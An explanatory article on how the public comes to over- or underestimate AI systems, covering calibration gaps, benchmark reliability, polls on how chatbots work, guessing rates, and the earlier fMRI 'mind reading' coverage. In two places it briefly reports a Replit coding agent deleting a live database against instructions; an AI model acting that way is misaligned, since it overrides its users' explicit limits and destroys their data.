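# How inflated public beliefs about AI capabilities form and what corrects them

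## What counts as an inflated belief about AI?

An inflated belief about artificial intelligence (AI) is a belief that an AI system is more capable or more reliable than tests of it show at the time. A deflated belief underestimates the system relative to those tests. People form both kinds of belief from headlines, product names, advertising, and a few tries of their own. Psychologists and science communication researchers study how this happens. Some of their evidence predates chatbots and comes from neuroscience, where newspapers presented brain scanning as mind reading and experimenters tested whether an unnecessary fact about the brain makes an explanation more convincing.

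Most of the AI systems that the public argues about are language models. A developer trains a language model on a large amount of text, and the model then generates text one small piece at a time, according to how likely each piece is to follow what came before. A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a product that lets people converse with such a model. The difference between a chatbot and its model matters when judging beliefs about AI, because a company can put a new model behind an old name, and one name often covers both a strong model and a cheaper, weaker one. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to score and compare systems. A benchmark score is usually the closest thing to an answer about whether a belief about AI is true, though it depends heavily on which questions the benchmark includes.

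### Four things to be wrong about

The simplest mistake concerns capability, meaning what a system can do on a task under good conditions, at least some of the time. Even accurate beliefs about capability go out of date fast. The maintainers of SimpleBench, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, used to claim on its website that people without special knowledge outscored every model. People scored 83.7%, and the best model at the time, Claude Fable, scored 81.9%. The human figure came from nine participants, so the claim was never very well supported, and the maintainers have since struck it through. A reader who remembers the old page and has not looked again now holds a deflated belief.

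Reliability is a separate matter. It is how consistently a system does a task across repeated tries and small changes to the task. Someone may know that a chatbot can read a chart but not whether it will misread one chart in five or one in five hundred. Surveys often measure this belief only in vague terms. In May 2025, 70% of 1,503 American respondents said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, according to *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026). They were right, but their answer doesn't show how often they expected mistakes.

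People can also be wrong about how a system works. The word "hallucination", commonly used for a chatbot's invented facts, may mislead them. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) objects that a hallucination is a false perception, and a language model perceives nothing. It also makes the stronger claim that such models, as predictors of text, do not assess whether their output is true. That claim needs qualifying, because a model's internal probabilities contain a fair amount of information about whether an answer is right, even when its text shows none of it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) examined the probabilities that three models attached to their own answers. A randomly picked correct answer had a higher probability than a randomly picked wrong one about 75% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

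Some beliefs about AI concern whether a system has a mind, with wishes or feelings of its own. No benchmark settles that question, and philosophers disagree about what would, so nobody can measure how inflated such a belief is the way they could measure a belief about the system's arithmetic. Beliefs about how a system works or whether it has a mind matter mainly because they shape how people expect it to perform, which testers can check. Someone who thinks a chatbot copies its answers from a store of checked facts will expect exact quotations, and someone who thinks of it as a thoughtful colleague will expect it to notice when a question is beyond its ability.

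### Measuring the error

Calibration is agreement between how often people expect a system to succeed and how often it does. A subtraction gives the size of the error:

calibration gap = expected success rate − measured success rate

Suppose a user expects a chatbot to answer 90% of her tax questions correctly, but it gets only 70% right on a test of similar questions. Her belief is inflated by 20 percentage points. If she had expected 50%, the gap would have been −20 points, and her belief would have been deflated. The comparison is valid only if both numbers refer to the same tasks and the same version of the system. *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), a small pilot study, uses the same measure, perceived correctness minus actual correctness, under the name "belief-performance gap".

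The expected rate has to come from asking people. Steyvers and colleagues showed participants a question with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. On multiple-choice questions, participants generally overestimated this probability. The models were GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, now several generations old. The researchers also chose questions that spanned the models' range of confidence, so the models got only about half of them right. For both reasons, the numbers can't be assumed to hold for the models of 2026.

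Steyvers and colleagues summarized such errors with a standard measure, expected calibration error. It groups judgments by stated confidence, takes the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages these differences, giving larger groups more weight. Using absolute differences keeps errors in opposite directions from canceling out. For example, a user might expect an AI to get 90% of arithmetic questions and 100% of photograph questions right, when it actually gets 100% and 90%. If he asks equal numbers of each, the signed differences average to zero, even though he is off by ten points on both. However, the measure doesn't distinguish inflated beliefs from deflated ones, so a reader who sees a calibration error in a paper still has to find out which way people erred.

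A person whose expectations match a system's accuracy may still be unable to tell its good answers from its bad ones. Someone who expects 70% on every question from a system that scores 70% is perfectly calibrated, but this doesn't help them decide which answers to check. Steyvers and colleagues also found that participants who saw only the models' ordinary explanations rated a correct answer above a wrong one about 59% to 60% of the time. That is not much better than chance (50%) and well below what the models' own probabilities achieved.

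### Capability against reliability

Many published scores give the share of questions that a system gets right in one try, and readers can easily mistake this for how reliably it would get them right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a November 2026 paper from a team at Google, measures the two separately using 544 questions that people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that have the same logic but different names, order or layout. Each of 18 models answered every question six times, without tools. Kelly and colleagues used those answers to calculate how often a single try is right, and how often a model would get a whole family right on sixteen tries in a row, four for each question.

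The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% when all sixteen tries had to be correct. All five reached 100% when one correct answer in sixteen was enough, so their failures came from inconsistency. A reader who sees a score of 97% and concludes that the model will always manage 97% of such tasks holds a belief inflated by about 11 points. The mistake is far larger with cheap, fast models. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite got at least one answer right in 98.8% of families but all sixteen right in only 18.6%.

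Scores fall when a model must answer correctly on all sixteen tries, partly because errors compound. The top scorer, GPT-6.2 Astra, failed on 2.2% of single tries. If those failures were random, it would get all sixteen tries right only about 70% of the time, but it managed 92.4%. Its errors are concentrated in a few questions that it misses nearly every time, and it rarely misses the rest. Other models vary more from one run to the next. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always missed and half from questions it sometimes missed. The two patterns can produce the same headline score but call for different precautions, because asking again exposes an unstable answer but doesn't help with one that is consistently wrong.

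Users also can't easily predict where a model will fail. Among the twelve best models, in most question families with any failure, the model failed on only one question and answered the other three correctly on all six runs. About 73% of wrong answers came from misreading an image. Human raters did best on the visual questions and worse on logic and arithmetic, while the models did better on logic and arithmetic than on the visual questions. Users who see a model succeed once and expect it to handle whatever a person would find equally easy can therefore easily be misled.

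Kelly and colleagues deliberately kept only questions that at least one model from an earlier panel had failed, so the exam scores probably understate how well these systems handle everyday requests. The selection mostly did not target the models under test, since 16 of the 18 came out after the team had finished collecting questions. The comparison with people is also weaker than the title suggests. The raters, working alone with pen and paper, got 90.8% of the original questions right, but each answered only once, so it is unknown how many people would be right on all sixteen tries.

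Even so, the scores show how one belief can change from inflated to deflated while the person who holds it changes nothing. Take someone who expects 90% from whatever model is current, and compare that with two successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable and with GPT-6.2 Astra, as Kelly and colleagues measured them:

| Model | Right on one try | Gap for a 90% belief | Right on all sixteen tries | Gap for a 90% belief |
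|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | +4.3 | 49.7% | +40.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | −3.4 | 73.7% | +16.3 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | −7.8 | 92.4% | −2.4 |

The 90% belief about single tries is too high for Claude Fable 5.1 and too low for its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, and both differences exceed the margin of error. (The last gap in the table, −2.4, is within it.) The same 90% is much too high for Claude Fable 5.2 as a guess about never failing. Results also depend on settings. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got all sixteen tries right in 67.6% of families at maximum reasoning effort, which uses the most computation before each answer, and in 35.3% at low effort. A statement such as "Claude gets this right nine times out of ten" is therefore hard to assess without knowing which Claude, at what setting, and when.

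Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, extended the distinction to agents, which are AI systems that act through tools such as a web browser or a company's database. They ran 15 models five times on each task in two benchmarks, one of general assistance and one of simulated customer service. For each task they computed (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and an agent that succeeds half the time scores 0. This keeps consistency separate from accuracy, and a manager can at least plan around steady failure. They also reworded the instructions, since one customer may write "end my plan" and another "cancel my subscription", and found that some models handled the rewording much worse than others.

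Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose considerably over the 24 months of model releases they covered, up to mid-2026, while overall reliability rose only a little. That small gain is not directly comparable with the jump from 49.7% to 73.7% between the two Claude Fable versions in the table. The sixteen-try score of Kelly and colleagues counts correct answers, so it rises whenever accuracy does, whereas Rabanser and colleagues designed their measure to be independent of accuracy. Their newest models are also older than nearly all of those in Humanity's First Exam, and their tasks take many steps, while the exam's questions take one. Their data do not show whether agents have become steadier since those models were released.

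### Practical costs

People who expect too much of a system accept its output when it is wrong, which researchers call overreliance. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a worker who overrates the AI's chance of success may hand over too much, while one who underrates it does by hand some of what the AI would have done well. Buyers face the same problem with more money at stake. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant, because a person checks its work, and still be unacceptable running alone. They cite a coding assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database against instructions, and a New York City government chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. In the experiments of *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people used AI for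 simple tasks more often than predicted, and the researchers found no evidence that it saved them time or effort. A government that overrates current systems may let them decide benefit claims without supervision, or focus on dangers that are still some way off. One that relies on last year's tests may underrate current systems and have no rules ready for what they can already do.

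## Does the public overestimate AI today?

Measuring the calibration gap requires knowing what success rate people expect from AI, but pollsters almost never ask about this. They ask how AI works, whether it does something better than people, or how much respondents trust it. Judging whether the public overestimates AI therefore means comparing those answers with other people's test results, which cover different tasks and usually come from a different date. This comparison can show whether some beliefs are accurate, but not others.

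People also picture different things when a pollster mentions AI. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults from February 2026. When asked which technology came to mind first, about three in ten people named chatbots, 8% robots or science fiction (including *The Terminator*), 7% images and videos, and 3% search engines. Two respondents may both say that they distrust AI when one is thinking of the Terminator and the other of a search summary. Much of the opinion is also second-hand. Nearly half of the respondents had heard a lot about AI, up from 26% in 2022, but 51% did not use chatbots.

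### How a chatbot gets its answers

In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and Tavern Research, a polling firm, surveyed 2,301 US adults and published the full data. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a reanalysis of those data, shows that 86% of respondents knew that chatbots write and answer questions with text. When asked how AI learns to write, only 39% chose the best answer offered, that it "read huge amounts of text from books, websites, and articles". A third thought that programmers had written down rules for writing, and 23% thought that people had typed in answers to millions of questions.

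The survey's best-known question was about what an AI does when it responds to a prompt. The most popular answer, at 45%, was "looking up the exact answer in a database". Only 28% chose "guessing what words should come next based on patterns it learned". Another 21% picked a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a human in the background writes each reply. Regular users did no better, with 27% choosing the next-word answer and 44% the database.

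Taken literally, the database answer is wrong, because a language model composes its reply instead of fetching a finished one. But many chatbots built on these models search the web before they answer, and search engines now put AI summaries above their results. In Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026), 60% of US adults said they read such summaries, and another 10% weren't sure whether they did. Someone who has mostly encountered AI in that form could reasonably say that it looks things up.

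Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 people use Copilot, the chatbot in Microsoft's Edge browser, to research a cooking ingredient and plan a day out. Most of them thought of it as a search engine that runs the query and condenses the results. Seymour and colleagues call this surprisingly close to how Copilot works. It sends a query to Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and its language model writes an answer using the results, a method called retrieval-augmented generation.

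The survey's database answer is still wrong about the word "exact", because the model writes the sentences itself and can misreport a page or cite the wrong one. One participant asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme and took a cited website for a reliable health service source. When the interviewer asked what the site was about, it turned out to be a course on talking to people in distress, with "thyme" as part of a mnemonic. The participant still thought the listed drawbacks were correct because they sounded logical, and only then began to wonder about them. Most participants took the presence of a link as sufficient evidence and didn't open it.

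Participants also commonly believed that Copilot would give the same answer if asked the same question later, as long as its sources had not changed. This overestimates its reliability. Copilot ran on GPT-4 at the time, and even the much stronger models that Kelly and colleagues tested in 2026 got some questions right on one run and wrong on the next. The study doesn't establish how common the belief is among the wider public, since its 20 participants were students at one London university, with an average age of 25.

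*How do people think AI works?* suggests that people who imagine AI looking up its answers will trust them too much. This is plausible and consistent with the unopened links, but the survey figures don't show whether people who believe this trust the answers more. Knowing the correct answer doesn't prevent people from misjudging AI either, because "guessing what words should come next" describes the weak chatbots of 2022 about as well as the best models of 2026. A respondent who knows the mechanism but takes "guessing" to mean that the system can't reason may underestimate AI more than someone who has never thought about how it works.

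### Whether people know that AI makes things up

In the same data, only 51% of respondents knew that "hallucinations" are things an AI system makes up. Users did slightly worse than non-users (49% against 52%), but the difference is too small to mean much. The question tested whether people knew the term: 21% thought it meant that the AI "creates images in its mind", and 18% thought it meant that the system gets overwhelmed by too many questions. People who gave these answers may still have known that chatbots get facts wrong.

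*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, June 2026) reports a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 people, conducted online between October 7 and 16, 2025, two months after the Searchlight survey. About 40% agreed that they knew what people mean when they say AI is hallucinating, but more recognized that AI can be wrong, with 74% agreeing that "even when an AI gives a definitive answer, it might still be wrong" and 66% that it may get a fact wrong. More than half said they had seen AI give them a wrong answer that sounded real.

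Some people agree with whatever they read, so agree-or-disagree questions tend to make respondents look more knowledgeable than they are. To guard against this, Eom and colleagues worded some statements so that the correct answer was to disagree. Two thirds of respondents disagreed that an AI connected to the internet will never make things up, and fewer than 9% agreed. Most respondents therefore seem to know that AI can make things up, which fits the 70% of Americans who had said in May 2025 that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. The claim that half the public doesn't know AI can invent facts is too pessimistic.

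Respondents knew less about when errors happen. Some 18% agreed that "with a well-written prompt, AI will always tell you the truth", and 31% neither agreed nor disagreed. Another 15% thought that AI makes things up only when someone uses it in a bad way. These beliefs are inflated, and the students in London showed a similar one when they blamed their own prompts for Copilot's poor answers. Someone who blames the user for errors can see a system fail repeatedly without lowering their opinion of it.

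Eom and colleagues also asked whether generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", and 42% agreed. The answers can't be scored as right or wrong because the statement is ambiguous. It is false if it means that the systems never act against instructions, as the Replit agent that deleted a live database shows, but reasonable if it means that a chatbot poses no danger until someone switches it on.

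### How often it makes things up

None of these surveys asked people how often they expect AI to give a wrong answer. Measured rates vary widely between models, as AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2025), shows. It launched in November 2025 with 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics. The firm argued that ordinary tests count correct answers but don't penalize wrong ones, which gives developers a reason to build models that attempt every question. At launch, all but three models were more likely to answer a difficult question incorrectly than correctly.

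The test yields two figures, which Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* counts separately in the firm's overall index. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model gets right. The firm calls the other figure the hallucination rate, although "guessing rate" describes it better:

guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ all questions not answered correctly

On most of the remaining questions, the model said it did not know. In the firm's tests in late October and November 2026, the guessing rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, compared with 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The last two ran at maximum effort.

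The last figure does not mean that 59% of Astra's answers are false. Suppose each of the four models answers 60 of 100 difficult questions correctly. (The highest accuracy on the firm's leaderboard in early September 2026 was 67%, for Claude Fable 5.1, so 60 is realistic.) On the other 40 questions, each model can either guess or admit ignorance.

| Model | Guessing rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Share of the answers given that are right |
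|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 2 | 97% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 4 | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 20 | 75% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 24 | 72% |

All four models have equal knowledge in this example. But a user who expects nine out of ten answers to be right would be slightly too pessimistic about the two Gemini models and too optimistic about the other two, by 15 and 18 points. The same belief about "AI" is too optimistic or too pessimistic depending on which company's app the person uses. The questions are deliberately hard, so errors should be rarer on everyday requests than in the table.

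A low guessing rate doesn't prove that a model knows much, either. Any model can reach zero by declining every question it would get wrong, even if that is most of them, and the lowest rate on the leaderboard in September, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model. The rates also change quickly. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) put its guessing rate at 51%, down from 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, with both at maximum effort and no loss of accuracy. Two months later, the rate had risen to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

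Surveys of trust can't be matched to measures of AI accuracy. In an August 2025 survey, the Pew Research Center found that 53% of Americans who had come across AI summaries in search results had at least some trust in them, but only 6% trusted them a lot. "Some trust" is a sensible attitude to a source that is usually right and occasionally makes something up, but also to one that is considerably less reliable.

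### Better or worse than people

Pollsters come closer to performance when they ask whether AI beats people at something. The polling company YouGov did so with 1,110 US adult citizens between July 16 and 20, 2026:

| Questions that require | AI is better than people | AI is worse than people |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 44% | 18% |
| Complex reasoning | 33% | 28% |
| Creativity | 25% | 37% |

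The margin of error is about 4 points, so opinion on reasoning was split nearly evenly. On factual knowledge, the 44% have the stronger case if the question is how much a system knows, because hardly anyone could get two thirds of a difficult quiz on 42 topics right. But YouGov's wording also allowed respondents to judge reliability, and the 18% may have done so, with invented facts in mind, while the others judged capability.

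Beliefs that underestimate AI are easiest to find in the area of reasoning. In 2026, AI proved mathematical theorems that had long been open. OpenAI reports on its launch page that *GPT-6 Astra* scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and has already helped to solve long-open problems. The advantage also extends beyond specialist work, since the five best models in *Humanity's First Exam* outscored the human raters on a single try at its easy questions.

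YouGov's respondents answered in July, before GPT-6 Astra came out in September, so it would be unfair to judge their answers against that model. But anyone who still thought in December 2026 that AI was worse than people at complex reasoning underestimated its capability, at least for reasoning on well-posed problems. The case is less clear for work that takes many steps, because the agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested, up to mid-2026, had gained much more in accuracy than in reliability.

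Other answers in the same poll suggest that people were not weighing test results. YouGov asked whether AI thinks better or worse than various kinds of people and public figures. The comparison with the average college professor was a tie, 30% to 29%. For Donald Trump, 52% said AI thinks better and 19% said worse, while the split for Barack Obama was 37% to 27%. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to rate AI above Trump, and Republicans were more likely to rate it above Obama, though the AI was the same in each comparison. Respondents were also more likely to say that AI thinks better than they do than to say it thinks worse.

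People's prior opinions of AI can affect how they judge its writing, even when they have the text in front of them. Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, gave participants in China two texts on one topic, one by a person and one by an AI, without saying which was which. About nine in ten identified the AI's text. Those who rated it lower said that it lacked evidence and reasoning. Those who rated it higher overestimated its evidence, praising cited studies that the AI had made up. The experiment used a single pair of texts and did not randomly assign participants' opinions of AI, so reading the texts may also have shaped those opinions.

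There is no agreed way to score creativity, and much of the disagreement over whether AI is creative is about what the word means. In 2025, Loakman and Lin (2026, *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*) surveyed 212 members of the public and 76 people who research or build AI, most of them in Europe. They found that 74% of the public respondents strongly rejected the idea that AI models can be creative, compared with 32% of the practitioners. Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners may count any production of new ideas as creative, whereas others require intention and lived experience. The 74% look too pessimistic by the first definition, but no test of AI outputs could prove them wrong by the second.

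### Beliefs about consciousness

Few surveys have quantified the belief that AI has a mind. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. They defined subjective experience as having a viewpoint from which a system perceives things or feels, for example, pleasure or pain. The median member of the public put the chance that some AI system already had it at 5%, and the median researcher at 1%. The averages were much higher, at 16% and 12%, because a minority in each group gave large probabilities. For the year 2100, the median was higher among researchers (70%) than among the public (60%).

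In 2024 the typical American did not think chatbots were conscious, and the typical researcher held a similar view. In Loakman and Lin's survey a year later, about half of each group strongly rejected the idea that AI models are or will become capable of thought or consciousness. Neither survey can show who is right. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, the public and researchers both gave a median chance of only 60% that people would be able to tell if a conscious AI system existed.

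One of their results concerns performance. Most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as well as a human therapist, judge or author of complex books. There was no such majority among the researchers for any task on the list. Someone who holds the public's view and reads a good novel by an AI has to conclude either that the system has feelings or that the novel isn't good. The second conclusion would be a deflated belief about something readers can check.

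### Optimism is not accuracy

The rest of the polling mostly measures hopes, fears and habits. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania repeatedly surveys a panel of US adults, most recently 1,320 of them in June and July 2026. In the February and March round, 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research and 19% on the economy. NORC (2026) found that daily personal use of AI in the United States rose from 15% of people in April 2025 to 21% in November. For its *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), the Reuters Institute at Oxford surveyed people in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US about their use of AI, its expected effects on society, and AI in journalism. These results don't show whether people overestimate AI, since a person can expect it to damage the economy because they have an accurate idea of what it can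 do.

Where the public and experts disagree about AI, the public isn't necessarily wrong. *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* (Petrova, 2026) describes a survey in which Philipp Brauner and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University in Germany asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts about 71 scenarios for the next ten years. On average, the experts thought the scenarios were more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. The experts gave expected benefits about three times as much weight as expected risks in their overall opinions, while the public gave risks considerably more weight than the experts did.

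How to weigh a benefit against a risk is a question of values, so no test can show that the public's weighting is wrong. The likelihood estimates are forecasts that someone could score, but Brauner and colleagues collected them in early 2023, and the ten-year period they cover ends in 2033. Until then, the gap between the groups shows that they disagree but not which is closer to the truth. The experts also have a professional stake in the technology, which might give them better information or make them more optimistic.

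Loakman and Lin found an even wider gap in attitudes, with 83% of public respondents and 46% of practitioners judging AI's present effect on society to be negative. Their data don't support their conclusion from such differences that the public needs to become better informed about the nature of AI. They never asked either group how well a system would do at a task, and the groups also differ in what they stand to gain, as Loakman and Lin point out when discussing copyright. Their sample also can't represent Europe, because they recruited it through university email lists, Reddit and a survey-swapping site, and about 30% of its "public" worked in technology.

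The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the only one of these polls that touches on whether earlier expectations were right. In March 2026, a slight majority of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected. If they remembered their expectations correctly, they had underestimated its progress. But people don't remember past forecasts very reliably, and respondents may have been reacting to the amount of news about AI.

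### Where belief is inflated and where it is deflated

The surveys do not show that the public overestimates AI across the board. The best-supported inflated beliefs are about where answers come from and what makes them reliable: that a chatbot retrieves an exact answer (45% of Americans in August 2025), that a good prompt makes it truthful (18% that October), and, in the small Copilot study, that anyone who checks a citation will find the claim there. The belief that chatbots look up answers is becoming less wrong as more products search the web each year, but it may be doing more harm, because a search box with links looks more trustworthy than a bare chatbot.

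The public is most likely to underestimate AI at reasoning, and probably at mathematics above all. The evidence is indirect, because the 28% who rated AI below people in July 2026 were answering a broad question, and YouGov did not ask whether they had heard of any of the theorems. Most probably had not, since half of adults did not use a chatbot that year. YouGov did find that people who use AI a lot were more likely to rate it above humans on all three kinds of question. This could be because they know it better, or because people who already think well of AI use it more.

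For most tasks that people bring to a chatbot, such as tax questions, medical symptoms or a letter to a landlord, nobody has measured how far the public overestimates or underestimates its accuracy. The direct comparisons of expected and actual accuracy come from laboratory studies, like that of Steyvers and colleagues, on models that developers have long since replaced. A pollster could fill the gap with existing methods. She would show a thousand adults ten sample tax questions, name a chatbot and its version, and ask how many out of a hundred such questions it would get right. She would then put the hundred questions to that version, ideally in the same week and in any case before the next release.

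## How did brain scans come to be reported as mind reading?

More than a decade before ChatGPT was released, newspapers were reporting that computers could read minds from brain scans. The episode is a useful precedent for AI because the experimenters published how often their systems were right and under what conditions, and other researchers counted the claims newspapers made.

### From blood oxygen to a guess

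Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, as the survey *Natural Image Reconstruction From fMRI Using Deep Learning* explains. These changes lag a few seconds behind nerve activity. fMRI does not record thoughts, or even the firing of nerve cells. The scanner divides the brain into small blocks, called voxels, and produces one number for each every second or so. fMRI decoding uses a statistical model to infer from those numbers what a person is seeing or hearing.

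Kay, Naselaris and colleagues (2008), in *Identifying natural images from human brain activity*, used brain scans to identify which photograph a person was looking at. They scanned two people viewing 1,750 black-and-white photographs and fitted a small model to each voxel in the areas that handle the early stages of vision. The model described which part of the picture the voxel responds to, and which line directions and level of detail it favors. It could then predict that voxel's response to a photograph the person had never seen. Kay and colleagues next showed the same two people 120 new photographs. For each scan, the program predicted the pattern of responses to all 120 photographs and picked the one whose prediction correlated best with the actual scan.

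Suppose there were only three voxels and two candidate photographs. The scanner measures 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6. The model predicts 0.8, 0.1 and 0.7 for a photograph of a barn, and 0.1, 0.9 and 0.3 for a photograph of a face. The measured pattern has a correlation of 0.95 with the barn prediction and −0.98 with the face prediction, so the program picks the barn. If the person had been looking at a boat, the program would still have picked the barn or the face, because those were the only candidates.

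With the real photographs, the program was right 92% of the time for one person and 72% for the other, compared with 0.8% for guessing. Kay and colleagues had averaged the responses to 13 showings of each photograph to get a clean signal. On single showings, accuracy fell to 51% and 32%, still far above chance. With 1,000 candidates, accuracy for the first person was still 82%. Most of the photographs the program wrongly chose in the experiment resembled the right one.

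The two subjects were Kay and Naselaris themselves, though being an author doesn't make a person's visual cortex easier to predict. They lay in the scanner on five separate days, according to the Gallant Lab's *Natural Images fMRI Data (vim-1)*, and kept their eyes on a small square in the middle of the screen.

Fox News' *Computer Uses Brain Scans to Read Minds* gave the 92%, the 72% and the chance level correctly, so a careful reader could have worked out what had happened, but the headline was misleading. The word "read" came from the scientists. Kay and colleagues opened their paper with the goal of being able to "read out, or decode, mental content", and went on to imagine a "general brain-reading device" that might one day show dreams. Neuroscientists use "reading out a signal" much as others talk of reading a thermometer, but most people take reading someone's mind to mean knowing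 what that person has chosen not to tell them.

### Films and stories

In 2011, Nishimoto, Gallant and colleagues at the same Berkeley laboratory moved from photographs to film, and from picking an image to producing one. They scanned three people watching about two hours of clips and fitted a model to each voxel. They then used the models to predict the brain's response to about 5,000 hours of YouTube video that excluded the test clips. For each moment of a test film, the program found the 100 YouTube clips whose predicted responses best matched the scan and averaged them. The result was a blurred moving picture, often with a person-shaped smudge where a person had appeared in the film. It was made entirely from other YouTube videos, though it looks like footage from inside someone's head.

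Language is harder to decode because words go by faster than blood flow changes. Scientific American's *A Brain Scanner Combined with an AI Language Model* reports that a single fMRI image can reflect up to 20 words, and describes how Tang, Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin got around the problem in 2023. Three people listened to 16 hours of podcasts and radio stories in the scanner, and the researchers fitted a separate model to each person's responses. To decode a new story, the program used GPT-1, a language model from 2018, to propose likely next words. It then predicted the brain's response to each proposed wording, kept the wordings that best fitted the scan, and moved on to the next stretch of the story.

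The decoder's output is a loose paraphrase. When a participant heard "I don't have my driver's license yet", it produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet". UT Austin's press release, *Brain Activity Decoder Can Reveal Stories in People's Minds* (2023), reported that about half of the text closely matched the intended meaning. Scientific American reported that the decoder captured meaning better than chance at 72% to 82% of the time points in a story. Both figures can be true, since doing better than random text is much easier than getting the meaning right. According to the release, the researchers picked its sample passages by hand to show typical behavior. That is reasonable for an illustration, but readers can't judge from those passages how often the decoder fails.

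Participants also agreed to imagine telling one of five short stories, and the researchers could identify which one from the decoder's output, according to *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023), a summary from NIH, the US agency that helped fund the work. The test therefore had only five possible answers. The decoder failed when participants named animals or silently told themselves a different story. It also failed on people whose data it had not learned from, for whom it "performed barely above chance", as Smithsonian Magazine quoted the paper. Huth was one of the three subjects, The Columbian reported.

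The university explained most of these limits in its release, but the same page directed readers to a New York Times article headlined "A.I. Is Getting Better at Mind Reading". The release also described a participant who was listening to a recorded sentence as having had their "thoughts translated". Scientific American said near the top of its article that fMRI "isn't a mind-reading tool", then reprinted the article in a special issue under the title "AI Mind Reader". Huth and Tang don't seem to have hidden anything. Edmund Lalor, a neuroscientist outside the project, told The Columbian that researchers were "very, very far away" from reading people's minds without their knowledge.

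### The decoders of 2025 and 2026

The 16 hours were the most obvious obstacle, and Huth's group has since eliminated most of them. Tang and Huth (2024), in *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, first trained decoders on two people who had each heard 10 hours of stories. A third person then listened to stories or watched silent films for 70 minutes, and another model learned to translate that person's brain responses into the patterns of the other two. The borrowed decoders scored a little over half as far above chance as a decoder trained on 10 hours of the third person's own data. Airhart (2025), in *AI Brain Decoder Moves Closer to Real-World Use for People With Aphasia*, a university announcement of a later version, gave the requirement as one hour. The headline of Live Science's *AI 'brain decoder' can read a person's thoughts* continued "with just a quick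 brain scan and almost no training", which omits the hours other people spent in the scanner.

*Mind captioning* (Horikawa, 2025) returned to many hours of scanning per person and decoded something closer to a thought. Six volunteers watched about 2,100 short videos. The program learned to turn each person's brain activity into the numbers that a language model uses to represent a caption's meaning. It then built a sentence word by word until the sentence's numbers matched those decoded from the brain activity. Comparing these sentences with the captions of 100 videos identified the right video about half the time, against 1% by chance.

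The volunteers also closed their eyes and recalled videos, and for the best of them the decoded sentence identified the right video out of 100 nearly 40% of the time. This impressive result comes nearer than any other decoding experiment to what people mean by mind reading. But the videos came from a set of 72 that the volunteers had practiced matching to written descriptions, and the description of each video appeared on the screen just before they closed their eyes to recall it. Horikawa's main analysis also averaged five attempts to recall each video, though single attempts gave reasonable results too. The captions he trained the decoder on described only what was visible, so the decoded sentences rarely mention emotions or impressions.

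Horikawa warned that the sentences his method generates from brain scans are a translation shaped by the language model and the training captions, and should not count as a pure readout of the brain. On the project's website, *Mind Captioning*, he answered a question about privacy by saying that the method needs an fMRI scanner and many hours of cooperation. He also chose the name "mind captioning". Scientific American's *AI Decodes Visual Brain Activity* opened with the claim, hard to call false, that reading a person's mind was "one step closer to reality".

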